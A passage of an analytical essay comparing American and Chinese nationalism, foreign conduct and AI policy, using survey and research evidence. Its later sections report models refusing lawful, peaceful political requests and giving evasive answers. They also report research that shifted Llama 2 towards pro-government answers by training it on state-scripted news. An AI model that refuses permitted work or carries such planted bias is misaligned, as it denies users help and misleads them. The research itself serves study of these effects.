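The best-known evidence on change over time comes from repeated surveys of Beijing residents that Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, worked on with Peking University. Respondents said whether they would rather be citizens of China than of any other country, whether China is better than most countries, and whether everyone should support their government even when it is wrong.

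ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings* summarises Johnston's results for 2002 to 2015. The share of people who strongly preferred Chinese citizenship fell sharply, as did the share who strongly agreed with supporting the government even when it is wrong. The share who strongly agreed that China is a better country rose slightly. People born after 1978 were less nationalistic than older people on every question. Answers could also change quickly. About half of young residents strongly preferred Chinese citizenship in 2007, and more than 70% did in 2009, the year after the Beijing Olympics. By 2015, barely a quarter strongly agreed with nationalist statements.

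Beijing may not represent the whole country, and this series stops early in Xi's rule. *Are Chinese Youth Becoming More Nationalistic?* (Shan, 2024) used several other surveys and found that national pride rose during the 2010s, while fewer people of any age saw the United States as a model for China. Shan agrees with Johnston that young people are less nationalistic than older ones.

People can love their country without wanting it to fight, so Jessica Chen Weiss, then at Cornell University, used five surveys from 1998 to 2016 to study what Chinese people wanted their government to do. One survey covered 5,445 internet users and another covered 358 members of the elite. *How hawkish is the Chinese public?* (2019) reports that majorities favoured higher military spending and would send troops to reclaim disputed islands, and that internet users and elites were especially hawkish. But Weiss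 thought support for sending troops would drop by about 20% if the question mentioned that it would mean a fight.

Weiss found younger people more hawkish than older people, while Shan found them less willing to use force against Taiwan. Both findings may be right, since a dispute over uninhabited islands is very different from a war against people who speak the same language.

More recent surveys suggest that attitudes to Taiwan have hardened. In The Star's *Most mainland Chinese citizens oppose use of force to unify with Taiwan* (2025), 55% of respondents opposed using force under any circumstances. The Carter Center's *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan* reports that this share fell to 51% in a pilot survey of 1,428 people in summer 2025 and to 38% in a survey of 2,506 that winter. Some of the change may come from differences between the samples. If Taiwan declared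 independence, 81% would support limited operations against its small offshore islands, but only 32% would support a full-scale attack.

### Comparing the two publics

In 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs asked Americans and, with the Carter Center, Chinese people many of the same questions. Smeltz and Dong, in *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do*, give these results:

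| View | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Our country's unique character makes it the greatest in the world | 69% | 53% |
| Our country should take an active part in world affairs | 90% | 60% |
| It should be the dominant world leader | 41% | 22% |
| It should share leadership | 48% | 66% |

The American answers about leadership come from 2023. In 2012, 70% of Americans agreed that their country was the greatest, almost exactly the share of Chinese people who now agree about China. The American share has since fallen, most of all among Democrats and independents. Only 39% of Americans under 30 now agree, compared with about six in ten young Chinese people.

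The wording of the question makes a large difference. In the poll that Fortune describes, Americans could also call their country one of the greatest, along with some others. Forty-four percent chose that answer, and only about a quarter put the United States above all other countries.

The method probably exaggerates the gap too. Americans answered online, but the 1,002 Chinese respondents spoke to an interviewer by phone, and people tend to give more socially acceptable answers to a person. Respondents in China may also be afraid to answer honestly. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, Carter, Carter and Schick used list experiments to measure the effect of this fear in two 2020 surveys of about 2,000 people each.

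Some respondents saw three harmless statements, and others saw the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". Everyone reported only how many statements they agreed with. If the average was 1.8 for the shorter list and 2.5 for the longer one, about 70% must support Xi, though nobody has revealed their own opinion.

About 94% of respondents said they supported Xi when asked directly, but his estimated support in the list experiments was 65% to 70%. Agreement that China has the best system of government was more than 85% when asked directly and just over half in the list experiments. Across the questions, respondents overstated their support by an average of 28.5 percentage points.

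Carter and colleagues measured support for the regime, so nobody knows whether their correction also applies to nationalism. If it did, the share of Chinese people who think their country is the greatest would fall from 69% to about 40%, well below the American figure. So the comparison is too weak to show that ordinary Chinese people are more nationalistic than Americans. But fear is a poor explanation for the decline in Johnston's figures, because people hiding their opinions would have given more patriotic answers as censorship tightened.

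### What the AI strategies promise

The White House's AI plan of July 2025 describes a race for "global dominance" and says that winning will bring a golden age "for the American people". It offers American technology to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. It presents foreigners mainly as allies, customers or rivals.

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 also treats the technology as a matter of international competition. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) connects China's approach to a history in which science helped rescue the country from foreign aggression and internal collapse. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China issued for foreign audiences in 2023, is much more generous to other countries. It says all countries have an equal right to develop AI and opposes using technological monopolies to obstruct them.

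China's conduct has not matched that promise. In October 2025, it announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing Chinese rare earths, a group of metals that electronics and chipmaking equipment depend on. Officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports for use in advanced chips and military AI. China introduced the rules in response to American export controls, but they also applied to companies in countries that had imposed none. In November, China suspended the rules for a year as part of a truce with the United States.

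The United States did not fully follow its stated policy either. Trump allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China on condition that the US government received 25% of the revenue. The sales might have helped Chinese companies catch up, so he was trading some of the promised dominance for money. Both governments used control over chips or the materials for them to gain an advantage. The American plan at least stated that aim openly, while the Chinese initiative made a public promise that other countries can quote back to Beijing.

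### Do leaders follow the public or lead it?

Chinese officials often say that public anger forces them to be tough. Johnston's results count against this claim, because China's foreign policy became harsher without a clear rise in nationalism in Beijing. Weiss thinks the public has some influence, since leaders fear that criticism could grow into a movement against the party. But that fear can also make them cautious about stirring up demands they can't meet. Tough talk may also win approval without fighting.

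The Chinese government can also decide when the public expresses its anger. It allowed large protests after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but largely prevented them when a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American spy plane in 2001.

An experiment at Tsinghua University suggests how much news coverage affects opinion. CISS's *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) describes an online survey of 2,000 people, some of whom read news reports about trade with the United States before rating it out of 100. The average was 41 among people who read nothing, 35 after negative reports, 48 after positive ones and 50 after neutral ones. Neutral reports may have raised the average because people's usual news was already hostile, though the survey doesn't show whether the effect lasted. Wang and Hsu (2025) argue that autocracies often shape opinion by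 appealing to views people already have, which would explain why the government can't create any attitude it likes.

American leaders influence opinion too. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) found that voters often choose a politician first and then adopt that politician's policy views. But Americans also hear from rival leaders and can remove a leader whose nationalism has become harmful.

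If AI let rulers do without public support, public opinion would restrain them less and their own nationalism would matter more. This is worrying in China, where Weiss found that elites were more hawkish than the public. A less nationalistic younger generation would also help less, because the present leadership might never have to hand over power to it.

### Would wealth make nationalism milder?

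People who feel secure may have less reason to fear foreigners. In the Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, 73% of Chinese respondents regarded the United States as a security threat, but only 42% of the wealthiest did. However, only a quarter of the highest earners ruled out ever using force against Taiwan, compared with 54% of the lowest earners. The survey had few respondents in either income group, and a rich person in today's China may think differently from an average person in a country that AI has made rich.

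Prosperity can also strengthen people's belief that their country is superior. Smeltz and colleagues found that 83% of people who thought the Chinese economy was doing very well considered China the greatest country, compared with 69% overall. In the United States, the belief that America is the greatest country became less common after 2012 even though incomes rose.

Greater wealth could still help foreigners even if nobody's attitudes changed. Suppose a government cares about a foreigner's welfare *b* times as much as a citizen's, and that doubling a person's income does them the same amount of good however rich they are. If the government could divide all income as it wished, it would give each foreigner *b* times what it gave each citizen. If *b* = 0.01 and each citizen got $50,000, each foreigner would get $500. If AI then made everything 100 times more plentiful, each foreigner would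 get $50,000, enough to live on comfortably.

A government that cared nothing for foreigners would give them nothing, however rich it became. Wealth also can't satisfy two countries that each want to be the greatest, or a government that wants everyone to share one identity. China has become several times richer since 2000, while its policy towards minority languages has become stricter.

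## What could people in other countries expect?

Foreigners can't vote in either country, so they have to judge both governments largely by how each behaves abroad. The United States has used force far more often than China and much further from home, but it has also given more aid. China has fought mostly near its own borders and lends more than it gives.

### American wars, coups and sanctions

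*Introducing the Military Intervention Project* (Kushi and Toft, 2023) counts almost 400 American military interventions between 1776 and 2019, half of them since 1950. The total includes threats, displays of force and covert operations, so many of the interventions were not wars (Responsible Statecraft, *post-9/11 era one of the most militarily aggressive in US history*, 2022). Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that violence in the wars after the September 2001 attacks killed more than 900,000 people, though America's enemies did much of the killing.

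The United States has also tried to choose other countries' governments. Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 70 attempts between 1947 and 1989, 64 of them secret. American agents helped overthrow elected leaders in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. In 1965 and 1966, American officials gave equipment and lists of communists to the Indonesian army while soldiers and militias killed at least 500,000 people.

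Donald Trump campaigned on ending wars, but ACLED, a group that tracks conflicts, counted about 600 American strikes in the first year of his second term, according to RBC's *Удары США по разным странам во время второго срока Трампа. Карта*. On 3 January 2026, American forces bombed Caracas and seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Legit.ng's *Full List of Countries Trump Has Attacked* cites the Venezuelan defence minister's count of 83 dead. It also reports that at least 45 strikes killed 151 people on boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs. UN officials called those strikes illegal killings.

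In late February, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and the Iranian Red Crescent reported at least 201 deaths in the opening attacks. America Strikes, a small news site, reported in November that an American blockade of Iran was continuing and that Trump was inclined to resume bombing in the new year if there was no deal.

Turse (2026) points out in *Trump’s Secret Wars on the World Keep Expanding* that Trump has never asked Congress to authorise a war. Earlier presidents also fought without clear authorisation. The checks that protect Americans from their president therefore give much less protection to people in Caracas or Tehran.

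Sanctions may kill more people than most of these operations. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (2025), by Francisco Rodríguez, Silvio Rendón and Mark Weisbrot, compared death rates in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. It linked sanctions by individual governments and blocs to about 564,000 deaths a year and found the strongest effects for American sanctions. Governments usually impose sanctions on countries that are already in trouble, so war or misrule may have caused some of those deaths. Even a much smaller number would be a serious harm to people who mostly had no say in what their rulers did.

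### How China uses force and trade

China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, when it invaded Vietnam and tens of thousands of people died within a month. Its forces have since killed 64 Vietnamese servicemen at a disputed reef in 1988 and 20 Indian soldiers in a border fight in 2020. Outside its own wars, China also armed and financed Cambodia's Khmer Rouge, whose government caused the deaths of at least 1.5 million people in the 1970s.

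People in Taiwan have the most to fear today. A 2005 Chinese law authorises force if the island secedes or peaceful unification becomes impossible. Chinese military aircraft entered Taiwan's air-defence zone about 380 times in 2020 and more than 3,000 times in 2024, and in December 2025 Chinese forces held live-fire exercises around the island. If China took Taiwan, its 23 million people would probably lose their elected government, as Hong Kong lost its partial democracy.

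An international tribunal ruled in 2016 that China's claim to historic rights over most of the South China Sea had no legal basis. China ignored the ruling. Its coastguard has since rammed Philippine ships and fired water cannon at them. In June 2024, its sailors, carrying knives and axes, boarded Philippine navy boats, and one Filipino sailor lost a thumb.

Beijing punishes more distant governments through trade. It restricted Australian wine, barley and other goods in 2020 after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. It blocked Lithuanian exports in 2021 after Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name. In November 2025 it told Chinese people not to visit Japan because its prime minister had said an attack on Taiwan might lead Japan to respond with force.

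The United States does this too. In July 2025, Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, partly because Brazil was prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, for attempting a coup. He has also repeatedly threatened to take Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO ally.

### Critics who live abroad

China goes further than the United States in pursuing people abroad for what they say. Freedom House recorded 1,219 cases between 2014 and 2024 in which governments attacked, detained or forcibly returned people living abroad, or used similar direct methods against them. China was responsible for 272, more than any other country. Gui Minhai, a Swedish citizen who sold books about Chinese leaders, disappeared from his flat in Thailand in 2015 and reappeared in Chinese custody. A Chinese court sentenced him to 10 years in prison in 2020. Hong Kong's police have offered rewards of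 up to HK$1 million (about $130,000) for help in arresting activists who now live in countries such as Britain and Canada.

The closest American equivalent is the CIA's secret detention programme after 2001. A Senate investigation found that the agency had held at least 119 people, at least 26 of them wrongly, and had tortured many. Those prisoners were terrorism suspects, while Gui's alleged offence was connected with his publishing. The Senate published many of its findings, though hardly anyone went to prison for the abuses.

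More recently, the US government has used its control over banking against foreign critics. In July 2025 it imposed sanctions on Francesca Albanese, an Italian lawyer and UN expert who had accused Israel of genocide and urged prosecutors to investigate companies that supplied the country. If AI made it cheap to monitor everyone's speech and payments, a government could impose similar sanctions on thousands of people.

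### Is China restrained or just weaker?

The argument that foreigners have less to fear from China (C4) depends on why China has fought so few wars. It has had much less ability to fight distant wars. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that the United States spent $997 billion on its military in 2024 and China $314 billion. The United States has hundreds of military sites abroad, while China has one acknowledged base, in Djibouti, and has helped expand a base in Cambodia.

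Growing strength seems to have made China more willing to use pressure. It built up its navy and coastguard, then turned disputed reefs into military bases and sent far more ships and aircraft to contested areas. But it did this without starting a war, even against the Philippines, which is much weaker but has a defence treaty with the United States.

M. Taylor Fravel's *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008) gives the best evidence of China's restraint. Fravel examined the country's 23 territorial disputes since 1949 and found that it had offered compromises in 17, usually accepting less than half of the contested land, and had used force in six.

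Fravel's explanation is less reassuring. Chinese leaders compromised most often when they faced trouble at home and wanted their neighbours' help, as they did after the Tibetan revolt of 1959. A government that AI had made secure would not need that help. Fravel also found that China tended to use force when its position in a dispute was getting weaker, so a dominant China might fight less often, though perhaps only because its neighbours had given in.

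America's record also suggests that power affects how a country behaves abroad. Kushi and Toft's totals work out to about 2.5 US interventions a year from 1950 to 1990, and more than three a year in the next three decades, when the Soviet Union was gone and no rival could stop the United States. The harm didn't rise with the number of interventions, because the wars in Korea and Vietnam were much deadlier than most later ones.

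C4 is therefore good evidence about how China behaves now, but only weak evidence about how it would behave if nobody could resist it. China has shown much less interest than the United States in deciding who governs distant countries. A reasonable guess is that a dominant China would mostly leave Bolivia and Ghana to run their own affairs, so long as they didn't recognise Taiwan or shelter Chinese dissidents. People in Taiwan, the Philippines and northern India would have much more to fear.

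### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States once had an advantage somewhat like the one a leader in AI might gain. It was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and some Americans wanted to use or threaten to use them before the Soviets caught up.

President Truman did neither on any large scale. In 1946 his government proposed giving an international agency control of atomic energy and eventually destroying America's atomic bombs. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to accept inspections while the Americans still had their bombs. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman supplied the city by air. He also moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but they lacked the equipment to carry atomic bombs. The United States also gave western Europe about $13 billion to rebuild.

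This is evidence of restraint, and China has no comparable case. But the American advantage was much smaller than it sounds. The United States had about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, and a team needed about two days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the attack could kill 2.7 million people, but that the Soviet Union would not necessarily surrender and its army could still advance into western Europe.

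So Truman never had a decisive strategic advantage. He declined to start a terrible war that he might not have won quickly. A president whose AI could disable a rival's forces without killing millions of people would face a much easier choice, and might regard doing so as the humane option. August 1945 is also a discouraging precedent, because the United States used its new weapon to destroy two cities when its enemy couldn't retaliate in kind.

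Truman's restraint depended partly on institutions and partly on his own choices. In 1948 he kept atomic bombs in civilian custody, although military leaders wanted control of them. In the same period, voters wanted soldiers home, and the armed forces shrank from 12 million people to about 1.5 million within two years. A government with an AI-run army wouldn't face pressure from families to bring soldiers home.

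China has had atomic weapons since 1964 and has always promised not to use them first. For decades it kept only a few hundred warheads, though it could have built more. In 2025 SIPRI estimated that China had about 600 and that its arsenal was growing faster than any other country's. Here too, China's behaviour has changed as its resources have grown.

### What each country gives and lends

For decades, American aid was the best evidence that the United States cared about foreigners. Its HIV programme, which George W. Bush started in 2003, has saved about 25 million lives by the government's own estimate. Foreign aid as a whole took only about 1% of the federal budget.

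The Trump administration dismantled USAID, the main American aid agency, and closed it on 1 July 2025. Cavalcanti and colleagues, in *The Lancet* (2025), compared death rates in countries that had received different amounts of USAID money and estimated that the agency's work had prevented about 91 million deaths over 21 years. They projected that the cuts could cause more than 14 million extra deaths by 2030 (range roughly 8 million to 20 million).

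That projection assumes that the cuts continue and that nobody else replaces the spending, though other governments and local health services may replace some of it. The figure of 91 million is also surprisingly large for one agency. Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development used a simpler method and estimated that the first year's cuts plausibly caused 500,000 to one million deaths. Nobody can count the deaths directly, partly because USAID also paid for many of the surveys that would have recorded them. But even the lower estimates exceed the death tolls of most wars.

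Few foreigners had any way to stop this. American aid groups sued, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion that Congress had approved. The United States also withdrew from 66 international organisations in January 2026. If foreigners depend on American generosity in the future, the results could be very good under one president and deadly under the next.

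China gives away much less. After the United States announced that it would leave the World Health Organization, China promised the organization an extra $500 million over five years, but it didn't try to replace USAID. Most of China's overseas finance is loans, often for ports, railways and power stations that Western lenders had declined to fund. AidData, a research group at the American university William & Mary, traced $2.2 trillion in Chinese loans and grants between 2000 and 2023, much of it to rich countries.

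*How China Lends* (2021), by Anna Gelpern and colleagues, examined 100 Chinese loan contracts. Many barred borrowers from revealing the terms, and some let the lender demand immediate repayment if the borrower broke off diplomatic relations with China. There is little evidence for the accusation that China lends in order to seize assets when borrowers default. Critics usually cite a Sri Lankan port that a Chinese company leased in 2017, but Sri Lanka owed most of its foreign debt to other creditors.

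### Sharing AI

Countries that get their AI from abroad care whether the supplier can take it away. Chinese companies have an advantage here because they release open-weight models, and Beijing can't withdraw a copy that another government already runs. Most leading American models run on their developers' own servers, so a developer can cut off a customer, and Washington can order it to.

But a free model is of limited use without chips, and the United States is far ahead in chips. In July 2025, Trump ordered a programme to export complete American packages of chips, data systems, models and applications, with government loans to help buyers pay for them. The packages offer better hardware than China can, but a country that ran its hospitals and tax offices on them would depend heavily on American permission.

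China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in the same month and has promised to train officials and engineers from poorer countries. So far these promises commit China to little. Neither programme would give foreigners a share in the profits or a vote on how the technology develops. Vashistha (2026) complains in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested and governed.

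Countries can reduce their dependence by mixing suppliers, as the American start-up Perplexity does by offering Chinese models. A government might run a Chinese model on American chips and store the data within its borders. It could do this only while both suppliers existed and neither punished customers for dealing with the other.

### Surveillance exports

AI can harm people in other countries even if neither power attacks them, because their own governments can buy it. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,636 deals in which companies sold AI to buyers in 136 countries. Chinese companies led the trade in facial recognition with 201 deals, followed by American companies with 128.

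American and Chinese exports of facial recognition differed more in their buyers than in their totals. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than strong democracies to buy facial recognition from China. The study found no such pattern for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technologies, so the result isn't simply due to poorer and less democratic countries preferring Chinese goods. These governments also bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest, and the purchases coincided with declines in the quality of their institutions.

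Uganda's police, for example, bought a $126 million camera system from the Chinese company Huawei. Security forces killed dozens of people during protests in November 2020, and the police said they afterwards used the system to find suspects.

The study counts deals, so a deal for a handful of cameras can count as much as one for a national network. It also can't show that the technology caused the institutional decline, because a government already planning a crackdown would want cameras first. Facial recognition is also only one kind of surveillance technology. In September 2025, an Associated Press investigation found that American companies had helped design and build much of China's surveillance system, sometimes marketing their products directly to Chinese police.

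Yoo and Mueller, the internet scholars whom ChinAI quotes, doubt that Chinese infrastructure spreads authoritarianism, but only for governments that "have not already embraced authoritarianism". Their claim is therefore compatible with much of what Beraja and colleagues found. A dictator who buys Chinese cameras already wanted to control his people, and the cameras may help him do it more cheaply. Facial recognition is also a more direct tool of control than the cables and network standards that Yoo and Mueller had in mind.

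The two accounts conflict mainly over weak democracies, where a leader may be tempted by repression but still face elections and courts. The trade data fit the idea that Chinese technology makes things worse there, but they fit equally well with the idea that leaders already moving toward autocracy choose to buy it. More capable AI would make the question more urgent, because buyers could then copy the methods used in Xinjiang with far fewer staff.

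### What people abroad think

In Gallup surveys from more than 130 countries in 2025, median approval was 36% for China's leadership and 31% for America's, according to Ray, Vigers and Ritter's *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*. Approval of America's leadership had fallen by eight points in a year, and in NATO countries it fell by 14 points to 21%, according to Gallup's *US Leadership Approval*.

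The war with Iran came after those surveys. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, questioned 42,151 people in 36 countries between February and May 2026. China was ahead in most of them, but the results varied enormously:

| Favourable view of | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 90% | 15% |
| Indonesia | 72% | 29% |
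| Nigeria | 78% | 63% |
| South Africa | 52% | 35% |
| Mexico | 59% | 40% |
| Brazil | 46% | 47% |
| Canada | 44% | 33% |
| Germany | 33% | 27% |
| Philippines | 40% | 56% |
| India | 23% | 45% |
| Japan | 11% | 50% |
| Israel | 19% | 81% |

The Democracy Perception Index, an annual survey for a foundation founded by a former head of NATO, had similar results. It scores countries by subtracting negative views from positive ones. Reuters' *Global perceptions of U.S. under Trump worse than Russia, survey finds* (2026) reports scores of −16 for the United States, −11 for Russia and +7 for China. According to RTVI's *Исследование*, people in 63 of 83 countries preferred China to the United States, most strongly in the Middle East, sub-Saharan Africa and the Asia-Pacific region.

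Much of this is disappointment with the United States. The American score has fallen from +22 in 2024, but China's also fell, from +14 in 2025 (ScienceBlog, 2025) to +7. In 45% of the countries Gallup surveyed, more people disapproved than approved of each government.

These opinions can also change quickly. Gallup's median approval of American leadership has ranged from 30% under Trump to 49% under Barack Obama, so a poll in 2026 partly reflects opinion of one president. The consequences of a decision about who should lead in AI might last through several presidencies.

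The surveys are more useful as reports of how each country treats others. In the 17 middle-income countries that Schulman and colleagues surveyed, a median of 75% said the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, against 45% for China. China also rated higher as a reliable partner, 69% to 49%. But people in India, Japan and the Philippines, which all have territorial disputes with China, prefer the United States. They have more experience of Chinese military pressure than Nigerians or Mexicans do, so their answers may be a better guide to how a stronger China would treat countries within its reach.

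Foreigners still rate the United States above China on how it treats its own people. In the median country, 39% said the American government respects its citizens' personal freedoms, and 26% said the same of China's. In 2023, nearly one in five of the world's would-be migrants told Gallup that the United States was their first choice, far more than chose any other country. Many people would apparently rather live under the American government than have it interfere in their own country.

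## Would American and Chinese AI carry different values, and could those values improve?

People in other countries already use American and Chinese AI, which may reflect its makers' politics. Today's models are therefore a partial test of the claim that the leading country's political system will shape how everyone uses AI (A1).

### How values enter a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the internet. In doing so, it learns facts and the opinions that the text repeats. Developers then ask people to compare the model's answers, and train it to produce the kind those people prefer. Many developers also write principles and use another AI model to grade answers against them. Laws can affect each of these steps, because a company that fears punishment will choose its text, its instructions to raters and its principles to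 comply with the law.

A government can influence a model's training text without regulating the company that builds the model. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched a public collection of Chinese-language training text for long passages from about 730,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents matched, which was only 1.64% of the collection but 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so the material had spread well beyond its original publishers.

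The researchers then further trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model that had been trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of cases. The original model called China an autocracy, while the retrained one denied this and cited China's "people's democracy". Training on other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but by less.

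Written principles can push a model in a very different direction. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic says the model should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A model that did this reliably could replace some of the protection that reluctant human enforcers now provide (A3). But the constitution covers general-purpose models, and Anthropic says it also trains some specialised ones that don't fully fit it.

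### Two rules on ideology

China's August 2023 rules also require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The 12 official values include democracy, freedom and equality as well as patriotism and harmony, so the phrase does little to define what AI may say. The prohibitions are clearer. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the article that bans content "harming the nation's image" or undermining "national unity and social stability". An accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen killings could easily break that rule.

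AI companies in China must screen out illegal content and retrain models that produce it. China's internet regulator sends teams to check how models answer politically sensitive questions. During a campaign from April to July 2025, it reported that one developer, BaiChuan, had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had improved their filters. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the compulsory registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

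President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) lists the order's two principles as truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2025), the government should "be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

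That December, the White House budget office (OMB) turned the order into contract terms in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Lawfare explains that agencies must ask suppliers for their usage policies, a description of the model and a way for users to report answers that break the two principles. The guidance exempts national-security systems and expires after two years. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, a law-firm analysis by Crowell & Moring, points out that the guidance doesn't bar agencies from buying any particular model.

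The order is less neutral than its principles. Its main example of a harmful ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, which Trump's opponents tend to support. The Brennan Center (2025), a liberal legal institute, predicted that the order would promote censorship, because agencies would withhold contracts from companies that didn't accept their definition of neutrality. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how much pressure the government can apply through contracts.

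Still, an American company that loses a contract can sell the same model to everyone else, even if the model calls the president a tyrant, whereas a Chinese company can't lawfully offer the public a model that says the same about Xi. An American company's owners probably influence what its chatbot says more than this order does. Waight and colleagues mention xAI's admission in 2025 that a software change had steered its Grok chatbot towards a particular political topic.

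### What the models refuse to discuss

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, and the five American models refused less than 3% of the time. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the time and gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time. The American models gave completely inaccurate answers 6% to 10% of the time.

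Some wrong answers left out the main point. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model said that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" but didn't mention the national system that blocks foreign websites. Another answer was made up, describing Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons.

Chinese models refused more, but the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that politics was a large part of the cause. Their developers might also have had less money or used different training text. The Chinese model that refused least dated from before the 2023 rules took effect, but Pan and Xu caution that none of this proves the rules caused the refusals.

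Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used newer models and a more precise test. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, then changed only the place names and the word for the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Some requests involved organising other people, while others only expressed an opinion. Four Chinese and four American models refused these shares of the requests in English:

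| Type of request | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Set in China | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| Set in a foreign democracy | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| Set in an invented place | 28.5% | 0.3% |
| Organising other people | 59.7% | 15.0% |
| Only expressing an opinion | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When asked to do the same for Chinese cities, it declined and recommended official channels.

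The Chinese models refused 54% of requests to organise support for the government, but 42% of requests to express criticism of it. This fits earlier research on Chinese social media, where censors often tolerated complaints but removed posts that might bring people together. A party that fears independent organisation has reason to dislike it even when the organisers support the government.

In a separate test, three of the Chinese models recognised that criticism was not organising 95% of the time, so they weren't refusing to help with criticism because they confused the two. Developers may be being cautious, since a company risks more by allowing a forbidden answer than by refusing a harmless one.

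American models were also more cautious about China than about other places. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that both DeepSeek R1 and Meta's Llama 3.1 refused political requests that showed hardly any malicious intent. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Chinese models refused more questions about Chinese politicians than about others, but also that models sometimes refused simply because they didn't recognise a name.

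The Chinese models were not unusually willing to help aspiring dictators either. Liu and colleagues tested models on another set of 144 requests for help with authoritarian politics, and several Chinese models were among the most likely to refuse. This might reflect a general tendency to avoid politics rather than a commitment to democracy.

### The maker or the language?

CAISI, a testing centre within the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also checked whether models repeat official Chinese claims. In September 2025, it tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones. According to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party claims as the American models did.

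The difference in percentage points was smaller than this sounds. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. In a later test with more questions, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and fewer still in Spanish and Arabic, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

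CAISI has an interest in the outcome. Trump's AI plan directed it to evaluate models from America's adversaries, and the commerce secretary announced the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". The test also measured only how often models repeat Chinese claims, so it can't show how often any model repeats American ones. CAISI's published findings on the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro cover capabilities and cost but not censorship.

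The language of the question also affects American models' answers. Waight and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave more favourable answers about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports the same pattern for GPT-4o and Claude Opus. In a comparison of 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the people who speak its language, models gave more favourable answers about governments that controlled their media more tightly. A Chinese speaker may therefore get some of Beijing's views from a California company's model, even though the company doesn't want to spread them.

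A model's refusals seem to depend more on its maker than on the language of the prompt. Pan and Xu found much larger differences between Chinese and American models than between the same model's answers in Chinese and English. But counting refusals misses answers that avoid the request without openly refusing it. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, such answers made up 23% of the Chinese models' political answers, compared with 2% in English. A foreign government that tested a Chinese model only in English, or counted only open refusals, could miss much of its censorship.

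Models from outside China also differ in their judgements. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues had models describe thousands of political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then measured how positive each description was. The results varied with the region of the model's maker and the language used. American models also differed from one another, so the values a customer gets from American AI depend partly on which company they choose.

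### Does censorship make models deceptive?

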